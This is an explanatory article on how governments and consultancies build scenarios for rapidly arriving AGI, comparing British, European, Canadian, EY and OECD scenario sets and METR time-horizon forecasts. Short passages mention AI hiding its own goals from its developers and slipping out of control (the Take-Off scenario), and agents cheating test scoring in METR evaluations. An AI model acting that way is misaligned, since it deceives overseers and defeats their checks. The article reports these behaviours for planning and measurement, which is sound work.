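# Scenario planning for artificial general intelligence that rapidly transforms science, government and the economy

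## What a transform scenario is

A transform scenario describes a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, arrives within a few years and sharply speeds up science, economic growth and the work of government. Governments, consultancies and research groups write such scenarios to see whether their current plans would still work if AI moved much faster than they expect. Some scenarios belong to a set, as in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for British policymakers. Others, such as the narrative *AI 2027*, stand alone.

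The accounting and consulting firm EY describes a transform scenario for American public officials, set in 2030, in its brochure *Will government shape AI’s future — or will AI shape government?* and the web companion *Four futures of AI*. Systems that come close to general-purpose reasoning have moved from the laboratory into daily use. Federal agencies use AI to model the effects of a policy before finalising complicated regulations, and many departments rely on AI assistants for analysis and drafting. Research institutes make discoveries faster. Government has changed its purchasing rules to favour AI, and agencies have redesigned their services around it. Oversight bodies struggle to keep up, and public trust is under strain.

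### Scenario, forecast and plan

EY attaches no probability to this picture, and that is the main way a scenario differs from a forecast. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, built on stated assumptions. It may include a "history of the future", the term that *Scenarios*, a short guide from the Institute for the Future, uses for the steps that lead from the present to the imagined world. A forecaster commits to a date or a probability, and later events can show that the forecaster was wrong. A plan is a set of actions with people and money assigned to them.

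Scenarios, forecasts and plans are easy to mix up. An official who reads a transform scenario as a forecast may dismiss it as improbable, though nobody claimed it was probable. One who reads it as a plan may take it as an endorsement of the future it describes. The Institute for the Future compares scenarios to a wind tunnel, in which an organisation tests its strategies under different conditions. These tests can be useful even if nobody expects the conditions to occur.

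### Dator's four futures

This type of scenario is much older than today's AI. According to *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009), Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, had by 2009 spent three decades sorting ideas about the future into four kinds. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), Dator recalls that he first looked for the one true future that good data and models would reveal. He gave up because he kept finding predictions that contradicted each other yet made sense on their own premises. He then collected predictions from corporate plans, politicians' speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and found that nearly all of them fit into the four kinds.

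In "continued growth", the official view of practically every modern government, the economy keeps expanding and institutions exist to help it do so. In "collapse", society falls to a lower level of development or dies out through environmental damage, economic failure, war or another cause. In "discipline", people decide that growth is undesirable or cannot last, and reorganise life around survival, fair distribution or deeper values. In "transformation", technology remakes life altogether.

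Dator meant "transformation" literally. It takes in robotics, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and the settlement of space, and it ends with humanity in a new "posthuman" form on an entirely artificial Earth. In a version he wrote for students at the International Space University, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work, and the old political and economic systems survive mainly as a hobby of a few old-fashioned human groups. A government that drafts its regulations with AI in 2030 is a modest change by comparison. Dator also looked roughly 20 to 50 years ahead, while current AI scenarios often look less than ten years ahead.

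He wanted groups to explore all four futures because he saw that almost everyone first imagines the future as an extension of the present. If terrorism is the worry of the day, they expect a future full of terrorism, and if times are good, they do not want to plan for bad ones. To counter this habit, his workshops give each small group one future, without showing it the other three, and its members must accept it as the world they live in. The group first works out what people would do all day, which present problems have gone and which new ones have come, and only then judges how probable and how attractive its future is. It also names five things to do now to bring about the good parts of that future and five to prevent the bad ones. At the end, each group reports back so that everyone hears about all four. For the Hawaii 2050 project in August 2006, organisers fitted out four large rooms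 as the four futures, and more than 500 citizens each spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms.

Dator insists that no future in the set is the best case, the worst case or the most likely, and writes that all four are equally probable in the long run. This is a sensible rule for a workshop, since a group that knows which future is "likely" will stop thinking about the rest. But there is little evidence that the four are equally probable, and later work suggests they are not. In *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024) used an adapted version of Dator's four, in which transformation means that the old system cannot be saved and one with new rules replaces it. (UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, teaches the same version.) They took 78 past sets of scenarios, on subjects from chemicals to public health, and judged where each field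 had actually gone. Seven of the 78 (9%) had reached transformation, including five of the 25 (20%) whose period had already ended. Only one field, the demand for broadband, moved directly from business as usual to transformation. The others first passed through a stage of disruption or compromise.

The researchers concede that the judgements behind these figures are subjective, and four of the five successes came from scenario projects that one of them had worked on. None of the fields had AGI to speed up change. Still, anyone who writes a transform scenario for 2030 assumes that a whole society will make the kind of direct jump that Hines and colleagues found only once, in one industry.

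### The label today

Consultants now use Dator's vocabulary, as in EY's four scenarios for government in 2030. In Growth, AI improves steadily and public bodies modernise without upheaval. Transform is the future described above. In Constraint, a run of failures and scandals destroys public trust, and governments tighten the rules. In Collapse, one dominant platform or a tight oligopoly controls the AI that the economy and the state depend on.

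The names nearly match those that the Institute for the Future gives to the Hawaii set: growth, collapse, constraint and transformation. However, EY does not credit Dator for its AI futures. *Unlocking Possibilities*, the EY page that presents the parent framework for business, attributes them to the firm's own analysis of "emerging signals and trends". EY explicitly credits Dator only for an earlier set of futures about climate change, which have almost the same names. In *Four climate futures*, Myburgh, an EY manager, writes that Dator's framework inspired that set. The AI set probably also derives at least partly from Dator's framework, but EY has not said that it does.

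The contents of the scenarios have also changed. EY's Collapse is not a collapse in Dator's sense, because the technology works and the problem is who owns it. The timing varies between versions of EY's scenarios. The brochure puts the leap in capability by 2030, while in the web version advanced systems become widely available "within the next decade". EY calls the scenarios illustrative and each one a "what-if", and it sells advice to their intended readers. The scenarios are good evidence of what the label now means, but not that such a future is coming. When EY first polled business leaders, half picked Growth as the most likely future, roughly as Dator would have expected.

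### What counts as AGI

A transform scenario depends on the arrival of AGI, but people define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, lists eight families of definition. It defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Stricter definitions require AI to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Others require the ability to automate AI research, or to pursue complex goals without being told how.

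Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean that economic growth speeds up tenfold, or that AI automates a large share of cognitive work. A scenario writer who assumes that transformative AI arrives in 2030 has already assumed the transformation, so the scenario can't test whether it would happen. AGI is the better starting point because the writer can then ask whether such large effects would follow.

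Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues report that when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same milestone, the median was 2116, 69 years later. These forecasts are now old, and the gap between them matters more than the dates themselves.

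The progress of 2026 has not settled the matter either. In September, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him, "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Huang had made the same claim earlier in the year using a modest definition, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that such claims succeed only by redefining a term that used to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

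A planning team has to state what threshold it is using for AGI, even if it doesn't settle this disagreement. If "AGI" means what Huang meant, a government could accept that AGI is already here and have no reason to change its plans.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that could count as its arrival. Capability is when a system with the required ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment is when people use it widely in products and everyday work. Transformation begins when its effects show up at scale in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

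A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The computer scientist is predicting when a capability will arrive, and the economist is predicting when it will transform the economy, which could happen 15 years later.

A transform scenario compresses those 15 years into very few, and this short gap is one of its boldest assumptions. The history of electrification counts against it, since American manufacturing as a whole saw the productivity gains only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software needs no new wiring. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment. Still, quick sign-ups are weak evidence for quick transformation. A factory owner in 1900 could also install an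 electric motor in weeks, but rebuilding the factory around it took much longer.

The stages also matter for policy because each brings different dangers. A system that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, while labour ministries can usually wait for signs in the job market.

### Planning without agreed odds

Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Planners therefore can't resolve the disagreement just by agreeing on definitions and then go back to relying on forecasts. The forecasts also change quickly. The median date AI researchers gave for human-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

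Defence ministries have long prepared for events such as a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely they are. They plan for an event if it is plausible, would matter a great deal, and would require preparation that nobody has yet made. Sarma and colleagues propose treating AGI the same way. They add that a probability alone is less useful than it looks, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether any available action would change that probability.

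Scenarios let a government begin work before the experts agree, but it still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend. A ministry has limited money and attention, so it cannot prepare equally for every plausible future. A cheap precaution is worth taking even against an unlikely future, but the future has to be more likely to justify an expensive one.

### Steady and accelerating growth

People describing transform scenarios often refer to "sudden exponential progress", by which they usually mean growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Exponential growth is steady, because the quantity grows by the same proportion in every equal period. If some measure of AI progress doubles every 12 months, for example, its growth is exponential but no more sudden in one year than in another.

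The table shows how many months a quantity starting at 1 takes to reach a given size. The first doubling takes 12 months in every column.

| Size reached | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 22.8 | 18 |
| 8 | 36 | 32.5 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 41.3 | 22.5 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 78.2 | just under 24 |

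Steady growth follows dx/dt = g·x with a constant g. In the other two columns, g rises with x. The last column fits the curve x = 1/(1 − t/2), with t in years, which goes to infinity as t approaches 2. No real process can do that, so a writer who assumes this kind of growth also has to explain what eventually slows it down.

The middle column is the hardest to plan for, because much of the time for preparation will have gone before planners can clearly see in the data that growth is accelerating. After two doublings, growth in that column is little more than a month ahead of steady growth, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in any real measurement. After ten doublings, it is three and a half years ahead.

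People usually expect acceleration because AI may come to do AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build the next one sooner. A "step-change", the term used in EY's brochure, differs from acceleration because it is a single jump, after which progress could return to its old pace.

### The chain of assumptions

A full transform scenario combines five assumptions. First, AI systems reach AGI within a few years. Second, they then do enough AI research to accelerate further progress. Third, the gains extend to the rest of science, including fields where experiments take months and are hard to speed up. Fourth, firms use the new systems and discoveries widely enough to change output, wages and jobs. Fifth, public bodies, which are seldom early adopters, take up the technology fast enough to change how the state works.

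The full scenario can be doubtful even if each of its assumptions is likely. Suppose a planner gives each of the five assumptions an 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Some later assumptions could still hold if an earlier one failed, since science could speed up a good deal even if AI never accelerated AI research. If only the last assumption fails, laboratories and companies still change very quickly while ministries work much as they do now. A government that had prepared only for EY's version would not be ready for that outcome.

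## Choosing the set of scenarios

A government that prepares for only one future takes a large risk, so planning teams usually write a transform scenario as one of a small set. The choice of the other scenarios also matters, because readers will compare the transform scenario with them. A team can use a fixed list of archetypes, combine several uncertainties and drop the combinations that make no sense, vary one driver while holding the rest constant, or write a single detailed storyline.

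### Archetypes, single drivers and storylines

Borrowing an existing set of scenarios is the quickest method. A team that adopts Dator's four futures, or EY's version of them, only has to work out what each label would mean for its own subject. This can take an afternoon, needs no AI experts and guarantees a transform scenario, since that is one of the labels. It suits a workshop for people who rarely look beyond the next budget. But the labels aren't specific to the subject, so "transform" doesn't help a team decide whether the ownership of AI matters more than its reliability, and two teams can use the same label for quite different worlds.

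Varying one driver works more like an experiment. In an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary only how fast AI capability improves. Their four scenarios have progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating, and each has two variants. In one variant of the stall, general ability stands still but developers still build simple agents that check their own work. The researchers assign no probabilities, and they concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios.

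This procedure fits a ministry that wants to know how far its plans depend on one factor. (The IMF's December 2025 exercise does the reverse, fixing capability and varying diffusion.) Holding everything else constant is difficult. Hobbs and colleagues write that progress could stall because of technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or government policy. A finance ministry would face different conditions in each case, even though AI would be equally capable.

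Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also mainly varies the path of capability. His *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years. AGI here means AI that can perform all human work tasks, a stricter threshold than most. The two AGI scenarios differ only in timing, so comparing them isolates the effect of speed. Business as usual differs more fundamentally because it assumes that people can always move on to more complex tasks that machines cannot yet do, while the AGI scenarios assume that human ability has an upper limit that machines can reach.

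A single storyline allows more detail than a set of scenarios but gives readers no alternatives to compare. *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, follows one timeline, as does most of *AI 2027*. A writer who has to say what happens each year soon discovers which steps are missing. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on Kokotajlo's story to find factors to track in its own scenarios, such as the supply of computing power and competition between developers. A single storyline therefore suits a specialist team checking whether a chain of events is coherent, or an exercise that needs a detailed crisis. It is a poor test of a plan, since the plan may succeed only because it happens to suit that story.

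When several uncertain factors matter and affect each other, a team needs morphological analysis. This means listing the possible states of each factor and removing the combinations that cannot occur together. The process takes months and many experts, so it makes most sense when a whole government will share the result.

### The British method

In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) describes how it used this method in 2023. The team first used desk research and workshops to identify 27 factors that were both very important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. These included limits on computing power, public attitudes to AI and the level of global conflict. The team then grouped the factors into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It treated developments it was surer of, such as some further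 growth in capability, as background to every scenario.

Next, the team gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and mostly responds to people's requests. At the high end, an early form of AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself. GO-Science admits that using only two extremes is an unrealistic simplification, but doing so limited the five uncertainties to 32 (2⁵) combinations.

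The team then tested every extreme against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13 of the 32. If the check was strictly pairwise, this meant ruling out at least three pairs of extremes, since each pair appears in only eight combinations. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting enough. The team brought back values between the extremes only after that, using scores from 1 to 5 and full narratives.

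The experts voted for variety, so the mix of scenarios is not evidence of what is likely. None of the five 2023 scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had high cooperation. The team had also decided not to include a largely benign future. It consulted more than 70 experts but worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. GO-Science concedes that it may have missed evidence as a result.

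### The 2026 set

In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science kept the method and most of the themes. It split labour displacement from adoption, because how many people use AI is a separate question from how AI affects their jobs. This produced six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. A high score means more capable AI, wider access to it, better security, more use, more replacement of workers or more international cooperation. The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories.

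| Capability trajectory by 2030 | Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues: AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
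| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Progress takes off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond the systems of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. They are also rough. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the narrative but 2 in an annex to the same report.

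In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 holds back investment, and firms give AI little autonomy. Open Frontier has equally slow progress, but models that anyone can download and modify nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both gain cheap tools. Augmented Growth is an economic boom in which people still supervise most work. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold most of the market, and only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. Take-Off adds AI that automates AI research and hides its own goals from the people who built it.

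The last three scenarios all contain AGI, but Transformation Economy is not a transform scenario despite its name, because lost wages and profits flowing abroad reduce British growth. Take-Off is the clearest transform scenario of the five. Augmented Growth is closer to EY's picture, with faster science, better public services and a growing economy, though growth only returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

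### A consistency check by hand

Six five-point scales allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, which is far too many to read. Analysts instead check whether scores are consistent with each other, two at a time, a step that Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, calls cross-consistency assessment. Six uncertainties make 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of scores, so a team has to make 375 judgements, which it can do in a few days.

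A smaller version uses three of the British uncertainties (capability, adoption and labour displacement) and gives each only a low and a high state, which makes eight combinations. The Government Office for Science says that large-scale displacement requires wide adoption, and that less capable systems are likely to displace fewer workers. If both statements are treated as rules, high displacement cannot be combined with low adoption or low capability.

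| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | Low | High | Strike out: breaks both rules |
| Low | High | Low | Keep |
| Low | High | High | Strike out: AI is too weak to replace many workers |
| High | Low | Low | Keep |
| High | Low | High | Strike out: too few firms use AI |
| High | High | Low | Keep |
| High | High | High | Keep |

Five combinations remain. The rule about adoption is fairly safe, though the office adds that even uneven adoption could eliminate many jobs. The rule about capability is weaker, since a modest system could still replace many people in a few exposed occupations. A team that dropped the capability rule would keep a sixth combination, in which mediocre AI is widely adopted and causes mass layoffs.

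Applying the rule about adoption would have revealed a mistake in the 2023 set, where the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce scored only 3 for adoption. The office raised the score to 5 when it revised the scenario as Transformation Economy, because job losses on that scale would require many more firms to use AI. The 2023 set had no separate axis for job displacement, so nobody could check it against adoption.

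On the full five-point scales, however, two rules still leave most of the combinations. If a team rules out displacement of 4 or 5 whenever adoption is 1 or 2, and whenever capability is 1, it removes 3,250 of the 15,625 combinations and leaves 12,375. Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that a full check can remove 90% or even 99% of a typical field, but 1% of this one would still be 156 scenarios. Two extremes per uncertainty are much easier to handle when choosing scenarios, and the five-point scales are good for describing the chosen ones afterwards.

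Ritchey distinguishes three reasons to exclude a combination of conditions: it is logically contradictory, experience makes it highly implausible, or the team rejects it on normative grounds. A team should record its reason for each exclusion, because judgements about what is implausible can be out of date within months when the subject is AI, while logical contradictions don't change.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

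*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) presents five scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations developed by taking the same method further. The team started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. It dropped a global economic crisis because a crisis would matter mainly through its effect on AI investment, and job losses because they would largely result from how autonomous AI systems become.

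The European method is stricter about independence than the British one, but it leaves jobs as a detail for the writer to fill in later. With the British set, an employment ministry can see job displacement vary separately from capability.

Each of the nine remaining factors became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. Nine questions give 512 (2⁹) combinations of answers. Ruling out one pair of answers to two of the questions removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total, so a single doubtful judgement can have a large effect.

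Some of the judgements are doubtful. The team ruled out an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could already speed up AI research, because they thought AI would otherwise probably not become a national security priority. But governments often act on what they expect, and either one could start a huge programme years before such AI existed.

Another rule depends on a definition that changes partway through. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out worlds with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no safety agreement. Its list of factors defines a narrow lead as less than one year, and a front-runner as a developer at least one year ahead of everyone else. An American front-runner would therefore contradict a narrow American lead. But when the centre explains the rule, it describes the American lead as at least one year. Under that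 definition there is no contradiction, and the rule would exclude a plausible future in which one American company is far ahead of all its rivals. Ritchey's 2015 paper recommends pairwise checking partly because it exposes unclear concepts, and the centre's definition of a narrow lead needed rechecking.

The team also left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. It said this was because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the benign case is unlikely. This is a reasonable way to keep the set small, but it means the set is not evidence that open models lead to disaster.

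The remaining combinations fell into about ten groups, which the team developed into five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* arranges them by whether capability grows fast or gradually and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The first draft of Arms Race ended in open conflict, but outside experts who reviewed it argued that the rivalry could last for years without a war, so the final version has an ending for each possibility.

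### Horizon and capability

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, published *Foresight on AI* in February 2026. Its four scenarios start from daily life: AI is present in every public space, people form close bonds with AI companions, institutions rely on faulty systems that nobody is accountable for, and automation reshapes work unevenly. The office illustrates them with comics and invented documents, including a letter from 2035 in which a car insurer apologises for its discriminatory algorithm. None of the four includes a take-off, and none covers what would happen if AI progress sped up or stopped. All four could come true at once. The set is useful to officials who work on privacy or consumer protection, but testing a plan against it does not show whether the plan would work if AI progress were faster or slower.

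| Set | Scenarios | Approximate end date | Does AI capability vary? | Transform scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 5 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Yes, three trajectories | Take-Off |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 5, with two endings each | 2029 to 2032 | Yes, fast or gradual | Take-off |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | 4, with two variants each | 2030 | Yes, it is the only driver | Progress Accelerates, for capability only |
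| Policy Horizons Canada, 2026 | 4 | 2035 | No | None |
| Korinek, 2023 | 3 | 2028 or 2043 for AGI | Yes, mainly by date | AGI in five years, for the economy |

The end date strongly affects what a transform scenario looks like. The British office kept 2030 in both editions, so the time available shrank from about seven years to four. In Take-Off, AI passes human experts from 2029 onwards, and by 2030 unemployment is above recession levels and growth matches the post-war boom. This leaves about a year for a change comparable to electrification, which took American factories decades. A team with a 2040 horizon could describe the same capability and let its effects arrive at a more believable speed.

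A short horizon also hides differences between scenarios. Korinek's "business as usual" and "AGI in 20 years" scenarios might look almost the same in 2030, because wages initially rise in both, even though they call for very different decisions about pensions or education. But a department setting its budget for the next three years may have little use for a scenario that extends to 2043. The British set addresses this by adding a short outlook to 2040 after each scenario.

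A team must also decide whether to vary AI capability across its scenarios or assume it is high. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department reasoned that its question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This choice lets it go into more detail, and a health ministry can't do much about the pace of AI research. But the three scenarios leave out the possibility that AI falls short of expectations, so a plan to train fewer staff because AI will do their work might work in all three and fail badly in Slow Burn.

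### The no-policy-change assumption

Both British sets leave out any new action by the British government, a rule that GO-Science calls "policy off". If a scenario already contained a new AI law, an official could not use it to find out what difference that law would make. GO-Science says it is implausible that ministers will do nothing until 2030.

The rule covers only the government that will use the scenarios. In Take-Off, the US government forms a partnership with its leading AI companies and China nationalises its AI sector. The scenario can include these decisions because a British minister has to treat them as outside events. An American official would have to change the scenario before using it, because one of its main decisions would be their own government's.

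The rule is hard to follow strictly. Augmented Growth scores 5 for global cooperation because allies, including Britain and the other Five Eyes intelligence partners, have agreed on safety standards. Britain's public services have also changed a great deal, which is difficult to imagine without decisions by ministers. So the most attractive scenario already contains some of the policy it is supposed to test.

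A set of policy-off scenarios will tend to look bleak, because it describes problems without most of the responses to them. It can also make new proposals look better than they are. Almost any sensible measure looks good compared with a government that does nothing for four years, but the real alternative is usually another measure. A team can correct for this by testing several policies against the same scenario and comparing the results.

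The Centre for Future Generations varies policy across its scenarios. The safety agreement is one of its nine questions, and the EU, whose officials are among the intended readers, would have to sign it. Varying policy is a good way to show where a decision might change the course of events. It is less useful for judging whether the agreement would work, because the writers have already decided what follows from it.

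### Signs of a badly chosen set

Readers tend to treat a middle scenario as the forecast. Korinek labels AGI in 20 years the "baseline" and places it between a conservative scenario and an "aggressive" one, so a hurried official will probably plan for the baseline and ignore the other two. Korinek did not say that the baseline was the most likely. He gave each scenario a probability of more than 10%, but even if the three were the only possibilities, any one of them could have a probability of 78% and the other two 11% each.

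The British set also has a middle trajectory, and "progress continues" sounds like a forecast. This trajectory is harder to misuse because it contains two scenarios that differ on job displacement, which is rated 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. The Centre for Future Generations' set has no middle scenario because each of its two organising variables has only two values. Before publishing, a team can ask a few outsiders which scenario they would base a budget on. If nearly all of them choose the same one, the set needs work.

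A transform scenario that is purely a utopia or purely a disaster is also a bad sign, because every plan will pass in the first and fail in the second. Take-Off is less extreme, since it combines medical advances and rapid growth with AI that nobody controls. But it is the only scenario that scores 5 for capability, and it scores 1 for both security and cooperation. If a department's plan fails there, the department cannot tell whether the cause was the AI's capability or the loss of control over it. The 2023 set was better because it had two scenarios at the top of the capability scale, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4. The office merged them because they overlapped. Giving Take-Off a second ending would restore the contrast with little extra work. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, for instance, can end in a calm period of useful, widely available AI or in a wave of automated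 cyberattacks.

Axes that are not independent are harder to notice. The Government Office for Science states that axes should be independent, but it admits that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. As a result, no scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. A reader may conclude from the scenarios that capable AI spreads quickly, when the Office assumed this from the start.

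The missing combination is high capability with low adoption, which the check by hand did not rule out. A few laboratories would have AI that outperforms experts, while hospitals, courts and most firms would still work much as before because of legal, organisational or cultural barriers. The office says that this could happen. To find such gaps, a team can draw a two-by-two grid for each pair of axes and place its scenarios in it. The team then needs to either explain why each empty corner is impossible or add a scenario for it.

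## Setting how capable AI becomes and by when

Every later step of a transform scenario depends on what its AI can do and from which year, so a team has to decide both before it writes about science or jobs. "AGI by 2030" is too vague, so the team needs to specify the kind of work, the length of the tasks, the success rate and the people the AI is compared with. It might assume, for example, AI that completes four out of five month-long projects in software, engineering and policy analysis as well as an experienced professional.

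The team should agree on this wording before it looks at dates, because otherwise it can find a definition to fit almost any year. The Government Office for Science drew on several kinds of evidence and on expert judgement to set the capability levels in its scenarios, and it warns that the higher levels are not simply extrapolated from one benchmark.

### How METR measures time horizons

The evidence planners cite most often is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

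METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can score. For most tasks, the length of the task is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate by task length and finds the length at which the curve passes 50%.

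The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. In the formula that METR (2026) published in a note on its modelling, the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is

T(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have a much better or worse than even chance of completing a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office could rely on such a system for the tasks it always solves, if the office could identify them in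 advance.

### From twelve hours to a working month

The Government Office for Science gives a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should abandon the assumptions behind late AGI dates once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, so a working month, or about 167 hours, is a useful target. Reaching it from 12 hours takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings.

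METR's 2025 paper found that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working month in about 27 months, in May 2028. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. At that faster rate, the horizon would reach a working month in about 15 months, in May 2027. Both dates are earlier than METR's original projection, which Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports as late 2028 to early 2031.

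The starting figure, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of its upper limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take.

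In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus gives its horizon as 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to infer horizons of 30 to 40 hours for late 2026.

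| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | If each takes seven months | If each takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.8 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| 5.3 hours (low end of the February range) | 5.0 | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| 66 hours (high end of the February range) | 1.3 | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 3.4 | May 2028 | July 2027 |
| 35 hours, November 2026 (middle of Todd's estimate) | 2.3 | March 2028 | August 2027 |

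With a doubling time of seven months, the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone moves the date by 26 months, more than twice as much as switching to the faster rate does. The newer figures hardly change the central dates.

The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time still depends on the starting date. The Government Office for Science compares the 12 hours with about 4 minutes in March 2024, which implies a doubling every three months. Lee attributes the 4 minutes to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and counting from then gives a doubling time of nearly five months.

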